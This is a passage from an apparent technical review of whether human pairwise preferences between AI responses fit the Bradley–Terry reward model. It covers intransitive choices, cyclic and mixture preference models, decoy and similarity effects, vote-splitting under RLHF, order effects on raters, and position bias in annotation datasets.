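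Six of the eight participants violated weak stochastic transitivity, always in the predicted direction, and Tversky judged the violation statistically significant for five. One student said in an interview that he took the bigger prize when the chances of winning were close and the better chance when they were far apart. He said he didn't think this might make his preferences circular when the interviewer asked.

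These results show that some people's choices can form cycles when an experimenter designs the options to produce them, but not how common cycles are, since Tversky selected both the people and the gambles. He also tested 36 other students in a single session, and 13 of them met the screening criterion with the original gambles. Only six did when he doubled the steps between the chances of winning, and eight did when he instead shrank the steps between the prizes.

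In another experiment, the options were more like AI responses because each had several qualities. Thirty-six students chose between college applicants described by their intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Tversky kept 15 of the students and chose five applicants for each, based on how large a difference in ability that student seemed to ignore. Of the resulting triples, 30.7% were cyclic, compared with the 19.9% he expected from people with consistent preferences and some random variation. None of the students had noticed the cycles. One student, when shown his own, said he must have made a mistake, but he called the rule a reasonable way to choose after Tversky explained it.

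### Shifting between consistent rankings

Tversky counted a student as preferring one gamble to another if they chose it more than half the time. Regenwetter and colleagues object that preferences counted this way can form a cycle even when the person has a consistent ranking on every occasion, as with the adviser who always picked the nearest meeting place. They propose a stricter test of whether a person is merely shifting between rankings.

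A consistent ranking can satisfy at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". So if a person always chooses according to a consistent ranking, even if that ranking changes often, the percentages for the three choices cannot add up to more than 200%. The adviser's were about 67% each, which puts the total right at the limit. Regenwetter and colleagues contrast her with another adviser, who picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90%, and C over A 30%. His majority choices fit the ranking A, B, C, but his percentages add up to 210%, which no mixture of rankings can produce.

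When they applied this test to Tversky's main experiment, six of the eight students exceeded the limit at least once, but only one did so by more than sampling error could plausibly explain. They also cite a 1985 reanalysis by Iverson and Falmagne, who kept Tversky's criterion but corrected his statistics, and again found only one significant violation. A Bayesian reanalysis from 2005 supported Tversky's conclusion, but it did not consider mixtures of rankings.

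Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 students they had not screened. Each made 818 choices, covering an updated version of Tversky's gambles, a set with equal expected winnings, and a set with prizes such as film rentals and coffee. Of the 54 sets of choices (18 people, three sets of gambles), two violated the limit significantly, both from the same person. This is about what chance would produce if nobody's preferences were circular. A count of cycles is also a poor guide to whether someone's preferences are circular, since the two significant cases contained 29 and 46 cyclic triples out of 200, while others that passed the test contained as many as 55.

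Choices can be compatible with shifting rankings without being caused by them. The student described above chose the first gamble over the third 70% of the time, the third over the fifth 60%, and the fifth over the first 85%. These add up to 215%, more than the 200% that shifting rankings allow, but with 20 repeats of each pair the excess could easily be sampling error. Regenwetter and colleagues estimate that their test would detect 77% of violations on average, but they drew those violations at random from all possible ones, and many would have been more extreme than the cycles Tversky predicted. The interviews also support Tversky, at least for the student who described the rule.

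Other evidence suggests that few people use the rule consistently. Birnbaum (2010) tested individuals' choices between gambles and found that few people's choices fitted any model in which people go through the attributes in order and ignore small differences. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) summarises the human research, including a recent study of moral judgements, as finding that choices are transitive once the analysis properly allows for random variation.

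The Bradley–Terry model fits this student's choices badly whether the student was ignoring small differences or shifting between rankings. The model requires the log-odds for the same three gambles to add up to zero, but they add up to about 3.0, with a standard error of 0.9. These figures somewhat overstate the evidence, because the triple was chosen after seeing the data. The explanation does matter for the remedy, since recording the occasion helps only if the person shifts between rankings.

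### Evidence on AI responses

Few studies, if any, have asked the same person to judge all three pairs among three AI responses, and none seems to have repeated those judgments often enough to distinguish a real cycle from chance. We therefore don't know how often individuals have circular preferences between AI responses.

Most preference data cannot reveal a cycle, because a typical response appears in only one comparison. The repeated judgements in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* involved only two responses per query. Asking people to rank several responses, as Kirk and colleagues did, rules out cycles because a single list cannot put A above B, B above C and C above A.

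Even a person who makes many choices may judge all three pairs in very few triples of responses. In *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026), five evaluators, apparently people, each judged 170 pairs per claim, taken from a pool of 130 generated replies. If drawn at random, those pairs would contain only about three complete triples. The paper reports that 83% to 89% of an evaluator's choices agreed with the ranking those choices implied. But each reply appeared in fewer than three of an evaluator's comparisons on average, and with so little data, even choices made by coin toss would agree with the ranking they implied about 80% of the time.

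Papers on AI preferences often treat cycles as an established fact. Raheja and Pochhi state that human preferences contain cycles, and *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) uses cyclic preferences as one reason to replace the single reward. Both are right that a single reward cannot represent a cycle, but neither claim is a measurement of how people choose between AI responses. Two papers that propose new models for cyclic preferences cite Tversky, whose main experiment involved eight selected students and five gambles.

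*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests its model on cycles among AI responses, but the researchers built the cycles themselves, and no person made the circular choices. They started from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI rated responses on instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness, and used a different criterion to decide each comparison in a cycle. Their model predicted all of these choices correctly, which shows that it can learn cycles. A Bradley–Terry reward model predicted 50% to 63% of them. The most it could have achieved was 67%, because no set of scores can correctly predict more than two of the choices in a three-way cycle.

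Other frequently cited figures come from LLM judges, language models that stand in for human raters. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) assembled 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions. It reports violation rates for three LLM judges (4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5) but none for the human labels. Many of those labels could not have formed a cycle, because they came from the vote totals of comments on sites such as Reddit, and comparing totals always gives a consistent ranking.

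Even if rates like these came from people, they wouldn't show much, since chance alone can produce cycles 12.7% of the time or more. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports a similar figure, 10.8%, for a small Llama 3 model. Intransitivity is a real problem for developers who use LLM judges, since Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that rankings of AI systems changed with the baseline system the judge compared them to. But LLMs behave differently across tasks. When Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, gave ten Llama models Tversky's gambles and similar ones, they found substantial evidence of a violation of transitivity in only 11 of 600 tests.

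### Models that permit cycles

The general preference model of Zhang and colleagues replaces each response's score with a list of numbers. In the simplest version, response A has two numbers, xA and yA, and the log-odds of choosing A over B are

xA·yB − yA·xB

The formula is skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping A and B changes only its sign, so the two probabilities still add up to 100%. If y is 1 for every response, the formula becomes xA − xB, which is the Bradley–Terry model with x as the score.

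The formula allows cycles, which can be seen by plotting each response's two numbers as a point on a plane. The model predicts that the rater will usually pick A over B if B lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from A around the origin. If A, B and C are equally spaced anticlockwise around a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin, B is a third of a turn from A, C from B, and A from C. Each pair then has log-odds of 0.87, so the model predicts that the rater picks A over B, B over C and C over A 70% of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove that with enough numbers per response the formula can reproduce any table of pairwise preferences.

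On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, their model scored 82.3% and Bradley–Terry scored 74.9% when both were built on a small language model. With a larger one, the scores were 91.9% and 90.6%. These higher scores don't show that people's preferences are cyclic, since a more flexible model can predict better for other reasons.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, point out that this model can't always represent an answer that beats every member of a cycle. Suppose the user from the first example also sees answer D, which has no errors, is 100 words long and sounds warm. By the user's own rule, D beats A, B and C. But with two numbers per response, D can beat only answers within the next half-turn, and A, B and C are spread round the whole circle, so no position lets D beat all three. More numbers help, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any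 fixed quantity of numbers, there is some cycle for which no position beats every answer.

Their solution is to add an ordinary score to the cyclic formula:

log-odds of A over B = (sA − sB) + cyclic part

D can then have a high score that outweighs the cycle among the others. For three responses, the split is easy to do by hand. Suppose a rater picks A over B 82% of the time and B over C 82% of the time, but splits evenly between C and A. The log-odds are about 1.5, 1.5 and 0, which add up to 3, so the cyclic part is 1 for each pair. Subtracting it leaves 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which scores of 0.5, 0 and −0.5 fit exactly. The rater's choices show no visible cycle, yet the cyclic part is larger than the score difference between neighbouring responses. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison would predict about 61%, 61% and 29% instead of 82%, 82% and 50%.

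Huang and colleagues report small gains over both earlier models on a newer version of RewardBench. They used synthetic data built from UltraFeedback to test how well their model handles combined scores and cycles, so their results don't fill the gap in the human evidence either.

A mixture model takes the view of Regenwetter and colleagues, that a person has several consistent rankings and uses one at a time. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, give each ranking its own set of Bradley–Terry scores. Ranking k applies with probability πk. The chooser then either tosses a coin, with probability αk, or follows that ranking's scores:

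P(A over B) = Σk πk × [αk/2 + (1 − αk) / (1 + exp(−(sA,k − sB,k)))]

If a user wants short answers at work and long ones in the evening, the model might recover two rankings even if no one recorded the time of day.

Chawla and colleagues developed the model for the choices of language models, which can answer the same question thousands of times. They presented each of the 1,225 possible pairs of 50 items in at least eight ways, for a total of at least 9,800 comparisons. On simulated data, the method recovered up to four rankings well, but five less well. They also fitted it to human answers to moral dilemmas and found two or three rankings, but the answers were pooled from many people, so the rankings could belong to different people.

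It is also hard to recover rankings from pairwise choices. Someone who splits evenly on all three pairs might alternate between the ranking A, B, C and its reverse, or between B, C, A and its reverse, and the pairwise percentages would be the same. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that, in general, comparisons of two responses cannot identify a mix of different preferences, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more responses. Chawla and colleagues can identify such a mix from pairs only because they assume it consists of a few rankings, each of Bradley–Terry form, over many items.

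### Serving a person whose choices cycle

Developers who regard cycles as mistakes can try to remove them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a data-cleaning process that corrects labels, or gives them less weight, when they form a cycle that contradicts a reward model checked against human-verified data. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) similarly treats a cycle as a sign that an annotator has been inconsistent or has switched criteria, for example by judging two pairs of sentences on grammar and the third on fluency.

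Correcting one person's choices based on other people's judgements makes sense when the annotator has instructions to judge only grammar. A user choosing between chatbot answers has no such instructions and can care about brevity in one comparison and warmth in the next, so the correction might remove some of the user's real preferences.

Another approach treats the choice of response as a game, an idea that Raheja and Pochhi trace to Nash learning from human feedback. The goal is a way of responding that no alternative would beat more than half the time. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all equally strongly, the solution is to give each answer a third of the time. Against this mix, any one of the three answers beats one, loses to another and ties with itself. Such a mix may not help a user who wants an assistant to behave predictably.

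Picking a winner by a series of comparisons is worse, as Tversky noted, because the result depends on the order. In a three-way cycle, the answer that enters last always wins. If the user compares A with B and then the winner with C, C wins. If the user starts with B and C, A wins.

A system that writes its own answers may avoid the problem. The user in the example chooses in a circle only because each of the three answers is worse than another in some way, and answer D beats them all. If no such answer is possible, the system can ask the user what matters. Tversky's participants generally thought that preferences should be transitive, and he cites a 1965 study in which people tended to revise circular choices once they saw them. In the example, the right answer depends on why the user ignores a single error. C is probably best if the user can't detect the error, since C has none, but B may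 serve just as well if the user doesn't mind one.

One person's data will rarely support a separate cyclic model. If a user made 20 comparisons, all within a single triple, the chance of detecting even the strong 73% cycle would be only about one in two. In practice, those 20 comparisons might not include all three pairs from any triple.

Tversky's proof suggests a test that doesn't need complete triples. If large differences in accuracy count for disproportionately more than small ones, the user's choices must cycle somewhere. A developer who can measure accuracy could therefore add one term to the model for how the weight of accuracy changes with the size of the gap, and estimate it mostly from other users' comparisons. Whether users differ enough in this respect to justify a personal estimate is an open question.

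## Effects of other options and of earlier comparisons

A rater whose choices stay the same when pairs are repeated and never form a cycle can still be influenced by the other responses shown or by earlier comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't allow for this because it assumes independence from other options, so adding a third response can take choices from the first two only in proportion to how often the rater chose each before.

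### Adding a third response

Imagine a user who asks how to repot an orchid and is torn between a careful 300-word answer and a quick 60-word one, picking each half the time. Research on consumer choice suggests several ways in which another answer could tip the balance:

| Added answer | Compared with the other two | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Clumsy, 350 words | Worse than the careful answer in every way, but more thorough than the quick one | The careful answer gains on the quick one (decoy effect) |
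| Exhaustive, 1,200 words | More thorough than the careful answer, but much longer | The careful answer becomes the middle option and gains (compromise effect) |
| The careful answer, lightly reworded | Almost identical to the careful answer | The two careful versions split their choices, and the quick answer keeps its own (similarity effect) |

An ordinary two-step choice can produce the similarity effect. If the user first decides between long and short, and then picks at random between the two long versions, the quick answer still gets 50% of the choices and each long version gets 25%, whereas independence predicts a third each. The odds of the original careful answer against the quick one have fallen from 1:1 to 1:2, although the user's opinion of both is unchanged.

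In the decoy effect, adding an option that is worse than an existing one makes people more likely to choose the better one. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, asked 153 business students to choose between products in six categories, with each product described by two attributes. In one problem, the target beer cost $1.80 and had a quality rating of 50, while its competitor cost $2.60 and was rated 70. The decoy cost $1.80 and was rated 40, so it was worse than the target but still cheaper than the competitor. In comparisons between groups of students, adding a decoy raised the target's share by 9.2 percentage points on average, though hardly anyone chose the decoy.

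The decoy effect violates regularity, the rule that adding an option can't make people more likely to choose one that was already there. This rule is weaker than independence. Random-utility models can handle near-duplicates by giving them the same random disturbance, but all such models satisfy regularity, so none can produce a decoy effect while the scores stay fixed.

The more useful result for a personalised reward comes from 93 of the students, who chose again two weeks later without the decoys. Leaving out the 11 choices of a decoy, they made the same choice both times in 432 of 541 cases. They picked the target only with the decoy present in 69 cases and only with it absent in 40, whereas chance reversals should be about equally common in both directions. The natural logarithm of 69/40, about 0.55, estimates the decoy's effect on one person's log-odds of choosing the target, whatever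 that person's original preference. An effect of that size would raise a 50% chance of choosing the target to 63%. The 95% range, calculated as if each student's six choices were independent, is wide, at about 0.16 to 0.93.

Huber and colleagues report the same data as a rise in the target's share from 53% to 56%, and attribute the small size of the rise to students repeating choices they remembered. Those repeated choices are counted in neither the 69 nor the 40, so they shouldn't dilute the log-odds figure.

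A decoy may help the target because people compare the options in pairs and credit the target for easily beating the decoy. Another explanation is that a beer rated 40 widens the range of quality, which makes the competitor's 20-point lead look smaller. A decoy rated 30 should then have worked better, but both kinds raised the target's share by about 13 points. The compromise effect has a simpler explanation, which is that people avoid extremes. Choosing the middle option may even be sensible, since the user can see from the exhaustive orchid answer how much there is to know.

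It's unclear whether any of this carries over to chatbots. The students saw each option's quality as a number, and marketing researchers later found that the decoy effect usually disappears when people taste a drink or judge a hotel room from a photo. Reading two answers seems more like tasting a drink than comparing ratings.

There is some evidence of decoy effects with text, however. In *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, Eickhoff (2018) had online workers rank three documents by relevance to a search topic. One was relevant, one was irrelevant, and the third was either a decoy (a worse text similar to the irrelevant one) or an unrelated text. Workers ranked the irrelevant document first 35% of the time with the decoy and 12% of the time with the unrelated text. That's a large difference, but seeing two documents on the same subject may have led workers to think the searcher meant that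 subject. The figures also pool many workers. In *Decoy Effect In Search Interaction*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in search logs that people clicked more on documents with a decoy nearby and rated those documents more useful, but the decoys were not randomly assigned.

### Why showing only two responses doesn't remove the problem

Most preference data come from raters who see only two responses at a time. The similarity of those two responses can still affect how easily the rater compares them. Amos Tversky and J. Edward Russo made this point in 1969 with judgements of the size of simple shapes. Similar shapes are easier to compare, so the probability of a choice depends on similarity as well as on the difference in size.

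In this example, A is the careful orchid answer from before, A′ is the same text with one small mistake corrected, and B is the quick answer. The correction is obvious when A and A′ are side by side, so the user picks A′ over A 95% of the time. But the user is torn between long and short answers, and one small correction barely affects that choice, so they pick A over B 50% of the time and A′ over B perhaps 53%.

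No set of scores fits these choices. According to the Bradley–Terry model, someone who is indifferent between A and B and picks A′ over A 95% of the time should also pick A′ over B 95% of the time. Using a different curve to convert scores into probabilities wouldn't help, because strong stochastic transitivity would still require at least 95%. When fitted to equal numbers of the three comparisons, the model predicts 80% for A′ over A, 68% for A′ over B and 35% for A over B. It wrongly predicts a preference for B over A because A lost so often to its own corrected copy.

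Thurstone's version of the model shows how this can happen. If the random disturbances to the rater's impressions of A and B have variance 1 and correlation ρ, then

P(A over B) = Φ( (sA − sB) / √(2(1 − ρ)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Whatever the two responses share affects both impressions alike and drops out of the comparison. If a certain score gap gives a 60% preference between unrelated responses (ρ = 0), the same gap gives 69% at ρ = 0.75. A Bradley–Terry fit would read the second gap as twice the first. A developer who mixes pairs of near-copies with pairs from different AI models could therefore overestimate how much a user cares about details that only show up in near-copies.

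*Similarity and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024) presents a theory in which, at the same difference in value, two options are easier to compare if they share features or if one comes close to beating the other on everything. The paper's measures of difficulty predicted errors and inconsistency in experiments where people chose between two options. The theory covers lotteries, payments at different dates and options with several attributes. It does not cover passages of text, for which someone would first have to decide what counts as a shared feature.

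The presence of B may also change how good A looks. *DeepHalo* (2026), a choice model that allows for such effects, starts with each option's own value and adds a term for every other option present. With two responses this gives

log-odds of A over B = (vA − vB) + (effect of B on A − effect of A on B)

The term in the second bracket changes sign when A and B swap places, as does the cyclic part of Huang and colleagues' model. Pairwise choices alone therefore can't show whether a departure from Bradley–Terry arises because the responses change each other's appeal or because the rater judges different pairs on different attributes.

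Responses that a rater remembers from earlier comparisons can also affect a choice, even though they are no longer on the screen. A 300-word answer may seem refreshingly brief to someone who has just read five rambling ones, but not to someone who has just read five crisp ones.

### The argument of *RLHF and IIA*

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, argue that the assumption of independence (IIA stands for "independence of irrelevant alternatives") can lead developers to reward responses that most people like less. The argument runs as follows:

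1. Almost any message has others that mean virtually the same thing. If "dog" and "cat" are guesses at someone's favourite pet, "feline" adds nothing new.
2. Adding "feline" should therefore take choices from "cat" and not from "dog", so human choices between messages violate independence.
3. Common training methods fit a model that assumes independence.
4. When raters choose one favourite from three or more responses, the fitted model blames a popular kind of response for splitting its own vote.
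5. An AI system trained to maximise the fitted reward then produces the less popular kind.

To illustrate the fourth step, suppose 60% of people like short answers and 40% like long ones, and everyone sees two short answers and one long one. Each short answer gets 30% of the choices and the long one gets 40%, so the long answer's fitted score is higher by ln(4/3), or 0.29. If everyone had seen one of each, the short answer's score would have been higher by ln(3/2), or 0.41. In general, the model underrates a kind of response if its share of raters' choices is smaller than its share of the responses shown.

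Xu and colleagues tested this with the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to answer concisely and GPT-4 more informatively. GPT-4 also acted as the rater, with instructions that made it favour informative answers about 70% of the time. When trained on pairs, the reward model picked the rater's choice in around 70% of test cases. When trained on sets of one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, it did so in fewer than half, because the rater favoured informative answers only about 70% of the time while GPT-4's answers made up 75% of each set. The demonstration used one question and no human choices, so it tests how the fitting method handles such data rather than how people choose.

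The third step is about the fitting method, so it applies to one person's data as well as a crowd's. The second, as Xu and colleagues model it, is about a crowd. Each simulated person in their theory always picks the kind of message they like and is indifferent between messages of that kind. Such a person satisfies independence, as an extreme case of the Bradley–Terry model with a huge score gap between kinds. Only the mixture of people violates it. But the argument also applies to one person whose preference varies between occasions, since a user who wants brevity 60% of the time and detail 40% of the time produces the same percentages as the crowd.

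The best reply to the vote-splitting argument is that developers mostly use pairs. Xu and colleagues concede that the flaw isn't pronounced when a reward is fitted to pairwise choices and then maximised. In a pair with one response of each kind, the two kinds are equally represented, so the kind most people prefer always gets the higher score. This doesn't resolve the problem of A, A′ and B, which arises in pairs.

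Xu and colleagues also suggest splitting a choice among four responses into several pairwise choices. The obvious method, counting the chosen response as beating each of the other three, fails in their own example. Raters choose the GPT-3.5 answer 30 times out of 100, which counts as 90 wins over the three GPT-4 answers. They choose a GPT-4 answer the other 70 times, which counts as only 70 wins over GPT-3.5. Asking raters to rank all four responses would avoid this, because each rater who wants information would put all three GPT-4 answers above the GPT-3.5 answer, giving GPT-4 210 wins against 90.

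Some training methods produce errors even when people compare only two responses at a time. Inclusive learning trains a language model so that the relative probabilities of two messages match how often people choose each. If people choose one idea over another in 60% of comparisons, but the preferred idea can be phrased in ten ways and its rival in a hundred, the trained model expresses the preferred idea only 13% of the time. This error comes entirely from the training method, since the choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula perfectly and could all have come from one person. Xu and colleagues expect the error to favour long responses, because long ideas can be phrased in more ways than short ones.

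Near-duplicates are probably common among chatbot responses, as *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) points out. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that, given accurate win rates for every pair, adding a copy of an existing response should leave the whole fitted reward unchanged. Adding a response that is not a copy can also change which response RLHF favours. In simulated pooled data, *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) found that RLHF almost always produced the majority's favourite of two responses, but switched to the less popular of the two when the data included a third.

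### When one judgement affects the next

Most of the evidence on earlier judgements predates today's chatbots and concerns labels or ratings. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, used a simple regression to look for carry-over:

label now = β0 + β1 × previous label + β2 × expert label

If workers judge each item on its merits, β1 should be zero. A positive β1 means that their answers shift towards their previous answer, and a negative β1 means that they shift away from it. They might shift away because a good item makes the next one look worse, or because another "true" seems unlikely to them after several in a row.

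In the task most like a pairwise comparison, workers judged which of two events happened first. Among reasonably accurate workers, β1, the effect of the previous answer, was −0.57 in log-odds. If a worker gave an answer half the time after giving the opposite one, they would give it only 36% of the time after giving the same one. In ratings of machine translations, the effect was positive but small (0.03 for good workers), and it faded as workers rated more translations. Averaging 15 workers' ratings didn't remove it, because they all saw the sentences in the same order.

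Mathur and colleagues recommend giving every worker a different random order, so that these errors cancel across workers. That doesn't help a personalised reward, but the effect may still be small. Suppose responses are placed on the left or right at random, and a rater tends to alternate between sides as strongly as those workers avoided repeating an answer. For a score gap of 1, the rater would pick the better response 72.7% of the time instead of 73.1%.

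Much of what shifts ratings cancels out within a pair, because a rater who becomes more generous to everything raises both responses and leaves the difference between them unchanged. Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022), in *The Crowd is Made of People*, studied people who judge search results for Microsoft's Bing. Their scores rose by about 1.1 points out of 100 for each hour worked. Judges whose first label in a session was "bad" were 9% more likely than usual to use "bad" again, and those who started with "perfect" were 47% more likely to repeat it. The first label's influence faded after about ten more labels.

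Tiredness is more worrying if it changes how closely people read. Thomas and colleagues found that judges spent 0.16 seconds less on each successive label and that their scores varied less as a session went on. A tired rater who skims two chatbot answers might miss errors and rely more on length, and the Bradley–Terry model would treat that change as part of the person's taste. Earlier answers would also matter if they changed what the rater cared about, as with the five rambling answers.

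Committing to a view early can do more harm than either. Eickhoff asked workers to guess a document's relevance from its age, its length and a meaningless number, then showed them the text and let them revise their guesses. Their final accuracy was 67%, compared with 81% for workers who saw everything at once. When the text came first, accuracy didn't suffer. A chatbot user who settles on a favourite after a few lines may also be slow to change their mind, although users don't have to state a choice that early.

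The direction of these effects varies too much for a standard correction. Thomas and colleagues cite an experiment in which people marked documents lower after a run of high-quality ones, the opposite of what the team saw at Bing. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) confirmed in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* that the order of items changes annotators' judgements of hate speech and offensive language. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), an annotator reported that after several highly subjective texts in a row, they tended to score the next ones as less subjective than they would have otherwise.

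### Tests on AI responses

The recent experiments on added options mostly test machines. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) added options to classification questions for an AI decision model called Jev. Adding a random or merely similar option changed Jev's top choice on 5% to 6% of questions, and adding a near-duplicate changed it on 15%. An added option that resembled the wrong answer took probability from that answer, which shifted the log-odds towards the right one by about 0.10. Eickhoff's workers shifted the opposite way, towards the text that the added text resembled.

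Older language models were no better as stand-ins for people. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) gave them product choices like those of Huber and colleagues. A decoy made Flan-T5 choose the target 20 points more often when the target was the cheaper product, and 18 points less often when it was the more expensive one. LLM judges are also sensitive to earlier scores. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), seven of eight models gave lower scores when the prompt included information about an earlier rating.

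There seems to be no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 in which the same people compared two AI responses both as a pair and as part of a larger set. Decoy, compromise and similarity effects have therefore not been measured in individual raters of chatbot answers, and neither has the effect of one comparison on the next.

Such an experiment would have to show some pairs twice with nothing added, because people reverse many choices anyway. At the 32% reversal rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, it would need roughly 340 repeated pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a decoy effect as large as the one on the business students. A group of raters could supply that many in an afternoon, but few individual users could, so a developer could measure the typical effect but not how far one user differs from it.

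## Effects of position and reading order

Even if a rater sees only two responses and remembers no others, one of them has to be on the left or at the top, and the rater will usually read that one first. In the Bradley–Terry model, neither position nor reading order affects the choice. If people do favour one position, some of their apparent preference for a response comes from where it was placed.

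Position and reading order could affect a rater's choice in several ways, which don't all favour the same response. A rater who has read the first response closely may skim the second and miss its best points or its mistakes. A rater in a hurry may accept the first response that seems good enough and barely look at the other. But the response read last is fresher in the rater's mind when they choose. A rater with no preference may click whichever button is easier to reach.

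### What people read before choosing

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) introduces PreferRead, a dataset of mouse movements recorded while 300 people compared pairs of chatbot answers. The researchers blurred all the text on the screen except the words under the pointer so that they could see what people read. Each person judged 10 pairs, and three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs. The software randomly placed one answer on the left and the other on the right.

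People reread something in 54% of comparisons. They returned to the response they chose in 38.4% of cases and to the one they rejected in 25.4%. They also skipped more of the rejected response (21.7 words on average, against 15.6 for the chosen one), mostly near the end. A mistake in the last paragraph may therefore not affect the choice, although a developer fits the reward to the whole text, including the parts the rater never read.

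These patterns would fit people stopping once they have made up their minds, as de Langis and colleagues suspect. But people may also have rejected a response because they stopped before reaching its best part. Re-reading is just as ambiguous, because the 74% of re-readers who went back to their chosen response last were perhaps checking a decision they had already made. The researchers randomised which side each response appeared on, but let people read in any order and stop when they liked. Finding the cause would take an experiment that varied the reading itself, for example by revealing one response before the other.

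The blurring may also have changed how people read. Some pilot participants complained that it slowed them down, and people who have to uncover every word might skip more than usual.

Skimming didn't obviously make choices less reliable. Pairs of people who agreed had uncovered 58% of the words on average, and pairs who disagreed had uncovered 57%. However, two people who both stop reading halfway can agree because they judged from the same incomplete text.

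De Langis and colleagues found no overall preference for the first or second response (p = 0.593). If their test used all of the roughly 2,940 usable comparisons, the first response's share was within half a percentage point of 50%, with a margin of error of about two points. That rules out a large average effect in this task, but not large effects in individuals, since opposite habits cancel out in the average. Counting each person's left-hand choices could reveal such habits. With ten choices per person, chance alone gives these counts a standard deviation of about 1.6. If everyone had a habit that shifted the log-odds by 1, half of them toward the left and half toward the right, the standard deviation would be about 2.7 for responses of equal quality.

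### How large the effect is in people

The largest position effect in people, by far, comes from programmers. In *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a code editor extension that suggests two ways to continue the user's code, one above the other. The user presses Tab to accept the top suggestion, presses Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one, or ignores both and keeps typing. Across 11,604 votes from 1,642 users, the top suggestion won 86% of the time. The order was random, so the top suggestions were no better on average. If the two suggestions were otherwise equally good, 86% would correspond to a log-odds advantage of 1.8 for the top position.

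Chi and colleagues did not think people were pressing Tab by reflex, because those who chose the top suggestion took a median of six seconds. But people who chose the bottom one took nine seconds, and only they took longer when the two suggestions were more alike. Many of those who chose the top suggestion seem to have accepted it once it looked usable, without comparing the two closely.

Figures for ordinary chatbot answers are much smaller and harder to interpret. In the dataset described in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%, a difference of 5.1 percentage points. The remaining tasks were ties after several annotators' ratings were averaged. Excluding ties, annotators preferred Response 2 53% of the time, an advantage of 0.13 in log-odds. Most of the difference came from pairs where annotators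 thought one response was only slightly better (18.5% for Response 2 against 14.8% for Response 1), which are the pairs a small bias should affect most.

However, a small difference in quality would produce the same pattern. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues suggest that stronger AI models may have written Response 2 more often, or that annotators may have favoured the response they read last. The annotators had also rated each response separately for helpfulness, and Response 2 came out ahead by a similar margin, 39.3% to 33.9%. This fits the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second, because the annotators could see both responses when they gave those ratings.

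*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a larger successor dataset, shows almost no overall lean. Across its 40,476 pairs, the average preference was −0.003 on a scale from −3 (Response 1 much better) to 3 (Response 2 much better), partly because opposite leans cancelled out. Preferences on programming tasks leaned towards Response 1, averaging −0.128, about six standard errors from zero, while the other three categories leaned slightly towards Response 2. The researchers again suggest uneven placement of AI models and annotator bias as possible causes.

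The newest human figures also don't separate the effect of position from differences in answer quality. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), experienced annotators compared 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. Excluding ties, they preferred the response labelled A in 58% to 64% of judgements on every criterion except safety. If position alone caused this, its effect would be 0.3 to 0.6 in log-odds, several times the figure for HelpSteer2-Preference. But five AI models wrote the answers, and the same percentages could arise if the better models appeared as A more often.

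At the other extreme, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare two chatbots side by side. Model A won 49.94% of them. The researchers link this even split to the balanced way the published dataset was put together, so it is not strong evidence against an average position effect.

Showing the same pair twice with the responses swapped avoids the quality problem, because each response then appears once in each place. Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024), in *PARIKSHA*, did this with 10% of their comparisons between answers in ten Indian languages, and the verdict stayed the same more than 90% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 68% agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, because each verdict was the majority vote of three annotators, who could also call a tie.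 If there were no ties and all three had the same chance of picking a given response, 90% agreement between majority verdicts would require only about 76% agreement between one annotator's choices in the two orders. Many pairs were probably also easy to judge, since the AI models ranged from GPT-4o to small ones that wrote poorly in these languages. The result makes a large position effect unlikely in this task, but it doesn't give the size of the effect for one person.

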